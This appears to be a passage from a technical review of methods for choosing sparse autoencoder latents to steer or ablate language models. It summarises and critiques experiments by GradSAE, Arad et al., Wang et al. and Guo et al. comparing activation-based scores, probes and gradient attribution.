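Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, proposed a score that also uses the model's output. Their method, GradSAE, defines the influence of latent c at token n as the drop in the output for the model's answer when the latent's activation H_{n,c} is set to zero. It then approximates this drop with a gradient:

g_{n,c} ≈ H_{n,c} · ∂(output)/∂H_{n,c}.

This is gradient times activation, or attribution patching with a zero baseline. GradSAE averages it over the prompt's tokens and keeps only latents with a positive average. For example, a latent with an activation of 20 and a slope of 0.01 has an influence of 0.2, while one with an activation of 2 and a slope of 1.5 has an influence of 3. Ranking by activation alone would put the first latent above the second.

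Shu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, with an SAE at layer 9 and questions from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with several questions about each. They used only questions that the model answered correctly. In the masking experiment, they set the top K latents to zero at every token and counted how many answers stayed correct.

The steering experiment also inserted the top latents from another question about the same passage, with the activations those latents had there. Steering succeeded if the model gave the answer to the other question even though its prompt had not changed. The comparison method ranked latents by their average activation. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

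| Latents changed | Still correct after masking, ranked by activation | Still correct after masking, GradSAE | Steered to the other answer, ranked by activation | Steered to the other answer, GradSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.4 | 30.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

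GradSAE clearly found latents that matter more to the answer. But its score approximates the effect of masking, so a masking test favours it, just as removal tests in vision favour occlusion. The comparison method, average activation, is also weak because it doesn't use the answer. Scoring latents by their correlation with the answer might have worked better.

GradSAE also beat the other methods on the steering test, which is further from the score's definition, but even its best setting redirected only 8% of answers. Shu and colleagues think that changing more latents makes the output incoherent, which would explain why success falls after K = 10.

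They also conclude that only influential latents can steer, because the lowest-ranked latents never redirected an answer. But these latents were inserted at their natural activations, which were probably tiny for many of them, so the test doesn't show what amplifying them would do.

### Latents that respond and latents that act

Arad and colleagues looked at what amplification does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which make the model produce it. They first use the logit lens, a technique that multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then compute two scores:

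- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.
- The output score comes from amplifying the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises, with a weight for its rank.

The output score needs one forward pass per latent and no gradient. It measures the effect of a large intervention directly, so a nonlinear response doesn't distort it as it would distort a gradient-based estimate.

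Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model bring up the topic, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

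To test the output score on a larger scale, they counted how often tokens from a latent's list appeared in steered text. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Layer depth doesn't explain all of the increase, because the average also rose among latents from later layers, where it started at about 0.8. But the output score and this count use the same list of tokens, so they were likely to agree.

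AxBench, a benchmark for steering, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings and ranges from 0 to 2. When Arad and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

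They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their filtered results with the lower scores AxBench had reported for SAEs. The scores rose by 86% and 21% over their own unfiltered run. Each concept at a layer came with one latent, so filtering out a latent also drops its concept from the average. The remaining concepts may be easier, which would make comparisons with other steering methods less fair. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

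The output score can also miss useful latents. A latent that makes the model write more formally might affect the output a lot without promoting any particular set of 20 tokens.

### Does interpretability predict steering?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole SAEs to see whether the more interpretable ones were better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which other texts would activate it. This measure uses only activations. They measured steering performance with the AxBench procedure.

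The rankings of the 90 SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering agreed weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative in the densest.

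Wang and colleagues then proposed selecting latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence. For the k most likely next tokens, they compute

C_k = −(1/k) Σ_j log p_j

before and after the intervention, and prefer latents with the largest absolute change. Unlike the output score, this doesn't depend on a list of expected tokens.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
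|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but these averages give about 30%. They also divided the ranked latents into tiers, steered with each tier and kept the best one for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the tier after seeing the results. Still, both selectors that score a latent by the output when it is amplified did much better than no selection on all three models.

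Wang and colleagues also report that interpretability was unrelated to the gain from selection (−0.069), and conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the latents that steer best. That doesn't follow, because they measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's original score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 150% for the other.

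### Why activations cannot determine the effect of an edit

These experiments show that choosing latents by their activations often works badly, but not why. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in an October preprint, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that observed activations and outputs generally cannot determine what an edit will do. An example they give for a related point illustrates the reason.

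Suppose a layer has two coordinates that are equal on every natural prompt, so H = (X, X), and the model's output is F = x₂.

1. A researcher records the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), with outputs 1, 2 and 5.
2. The rule F = x₂ fits these data, but so do F = x₁ and F = 10x₁ − 9x₂.
3. The researcher now adds 1 to the first coordinate, which moves (2, 2) to (3, 2). The three rules give outputs of 2, 3 and 12, so the edit has an effect of 0, 1 or 10.
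4. More prompts don't help, because the coordinates are equal on all of them.

A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1 whichever rule is true. It predicts that the edit will raise the output by 1, although the real model's output does not depend on that coordinate.

The general proof works the same way. We pick a direction perpendicular to all differences between observed activations, and add to F a term that varies only along that direction. The outputs on observed activations stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from those activations and outputs, including correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients. But if the average edit has a component along the direction, the added term can give the edit an effect of any size and either sign.

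The result assumes that nothing else is known about F. Someone who has the model's weights can distinguish x₁ from x₂ by running a backward pass to compute the gradient at each activation. The theorem therefore gives researchers who work on open models a reason to use gradients.

Guo and colleagues also checked how much of a typical steering edit lies outside the observed differences. The median was over 99.9% in each of four models. However, they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. The differences between 11 points span at most ten dimensions, while the activations had at least several hundred at each position, so such a high figure was almost inevitable. It doesn't show how much of an edit would lie outside the differences found in a large and varied dataset.

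### Three reasons for a probe to differ from the gradient

To compare a probe with a gradient, one needs predictions for the same edit. The probe predicts its coefficient times the average change in the latent's score. The gradient predicts the average over prompts of the edit times the slope, which Guo and colleagues call the intervention attribution. They prove that

probe − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

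Their simplest examples isolate one term each:

| Term | Activations and output | Edit | Probe | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1, F = x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | H = (X, X), F = x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2, F = x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The Stein residual arises when the output is curved. For example, a straight line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1, but the curve x³ has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual disappears if the model is linear or the activations follow a normal distribution.

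The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's coordinate varies with something that the edit doesn't change. In SAE work, this is often the same latent at a different token. If a probe uses only the last token and a latent is never active there, the probe predicts that ablating the latent will have no effect, however much its activation at earlier tokens matters.

The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation because the size of the edit depends on the prompt. In the last example, the edit is 0 on prompts where the slope is 0, and −2 where the slope is 1. Their average product is −1 and the product of their averages is −½, so the covariance is −½. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so its covariance is zero.

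The probe's prediction can differ from the attribution without being wrong. In the last example, setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and changes nothing on the others. The measured effect is −½, exactly as the probe predicts, while the attribution is too large by a factor of two because gradient times activation always doubles a squared term. Only measured interventions can show whether the probe or the gradient predicts better on a real model.

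### Predicting measured interventions

Guo and colleagues measured them on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE at a middle layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts with FDFI, a statistical method that accounts for correlations between latents and uses activations and outputs but no gradients. They ran the comparison on 1,755 other prompts.

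The table's ratio column gives the median size of the attribution for a steering edit, as a percentage of the probe coefficient. The other columns are for ablating single latents. The probe uses only the last token.

| Model | Ratio | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
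| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

Small samples can inflate probe coefficients, but not enough to explain ratios this low. Guo and colleagues simulated the effect of noise alone, assuming the true coefficient equalled the attribution, and got typical ratios of 7 to 23%. The low ratios don't show that probes rank latents badly, because coefficients that were all 30 times too large would still put the latents in the right order.

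The probe's sign errors are more serious, though less so than they appear. The probe gets the sign right less than half the time, which is worse than chance, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong and the probe predicts zero for every latent that is inactive at the last token. In a later analysis, they fitted probes to activations averaged over all tokens, which nearly eliminated this problem. These probes still overstated the attribution and differed from it in sign for 16 to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the probe.

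The gradient also had the advantage of using each prompt's own slope, while the probe used one slope for a whole group of prompts, but this explains only a small part of the difference. When Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's gradient with the average from the other prompts in its group, the error on GPT-2 rose from 0.026 to 0.054, still far below the probe's 0.329.

For steering, the result depends on how far one moves the activation. Guo and colleagues first steered the latents with the largest probe coefficients by a quarter of a standard deviation. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 latent-task pairs, and the typical ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.00. The attribution is a slope, which by definition gives the effect of a very small step, so this agreement mainly confirms that the calculations were correct. These steps typically changed the probability of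 the answer by less than 0.1%, too little to be useful.

They then steered with the FDFI latents by multiples of each latent's largest observed activation. When the amount equaled that activation, the attribution had the right sign for about 95 to 98% of latents, and the measured effect differed from it by more than half of its size for 4 to 24%, depending on the model. At five times that activation, the effect differed by that much for 65 to 74% of the FDFI latents, compared with 39 to 60% of the latents with the largest probe coefficients. The attribution was still closer than the probe coefficient for at least 95% of latents, but this is easy to achieve because the coefficient is typically dozens of times too large.

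Steering at one times the largest activation changed the model's top answer in 5 to 22% of cases, and steering at five times changed it in 30 to 68%. Gradients became unreliable at about the strength where steering started to work consistently. Arad and colleagues' output score avoids this problem because it tests a strong intervention directly.

### Choosing latents

Guo and colleagues next checked which score gave the top rank to the latent with the largest steering effect per unit of displacement. They did this for the 28 combinations of model and task in which FDFI had selected at least two latents. Random guessing would find that latent in about 3 of the 28.

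| Steering distance | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Largest observed activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five times the largest activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Neither FDFI nor the probe did noticeably better than guessing at any distance. The attribution did much better at the shorter distances, but at the longest it was right only five times. Guo and colleagues computed the attribution and the steering effects on the same prompts, so the first row in particular makes the attribution look better than it is.

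A separate experiment avoided this overlap by using some prompts to choose sets of up to ten latents and other prompts to ablate them. It compared the sets by the absolute size of their average effect. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. They had larger effects than sets chosen by class-mean differences in 24 of the 28.

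On GPT-2, the average effect was 0.467 for the sets chosen by attribution and 0.013 for the sets chosen by probe coefficients. Latents with large coefficients seem to be active so rarely that ablating them usually changes nothing. A latent with little variance can get a large coefficient because the variance is in the denominator of β. When Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the edit, the attribution sets still scored higher.

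The comparison with FDFI was much closer. The attribution sets had larger effects in 23 of the 28 combinations, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. The 95% interval for the overall difference, allowing for the choice of tasks, ran from −0.18 to 1.44. So a good method based on activations may sometimes find latents that are nearly as effective as those found by attribution, though no such method can guarantee the right answer.

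One prompt shows how the two methods can differ. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first for this task changed that probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, with an edit a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example with a rule that required attribution to have done better, so it illustrates the difference but adds no further evidence.

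They also designed the ranking and set comparisons after seeing their main results, although they fixed the rules for the set comparison before running it. The experiments tested only one layer per model, so they don't show how the scores compare in early layers, where earlier tests found larger gradient errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, FDFI selected so few latents that most results rest on 23 latent-task pairs.

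A large ablation effect isn't always the goal. The attribution sets were chosen to maximise the predicted size of the effect, whether it raised or lowered the probability of the answer. Correcting a mistake requires a change in the right direction with few side effects, and the experiment didn't measure direction or side effects.

### How this applies to TCAV

TCAV, which Guo and colleagues don't discuss, combines the two kinds of information they compare. Its concept direction v comes from a probe, and the slope along v comes from the network. That slope is the attribution of a steering edit along v, so the non-identification result doesn't apply to it.

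The data still determine the direction, so the problem returns. Suppose again that H = (X, X), that X is high on striped pictures and low on others, and that the class score is x₂. A classifier can recognise stripes equally well from x₁, x₂ or both. If it uses only x₁, the slope of the class score along its direction v is 0, and so is the TCAV score. If it uses x₂ or both, the slope is positive and the TCAV score is 1. Each slope is correct for its direction, but we can't tell from the pictures which direction is "stripes". The irrelevant colour directions in the test with coloured bars got extreme scores for a similar reason.

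An SAE latent has a fixed decoder direction, so researchers who steer with it move along the same direction whose slope they computed. The name they give the latent doesn't affect their prediction of what a small edit will do, but it has to be right if they claim that the model relies on the named concept.
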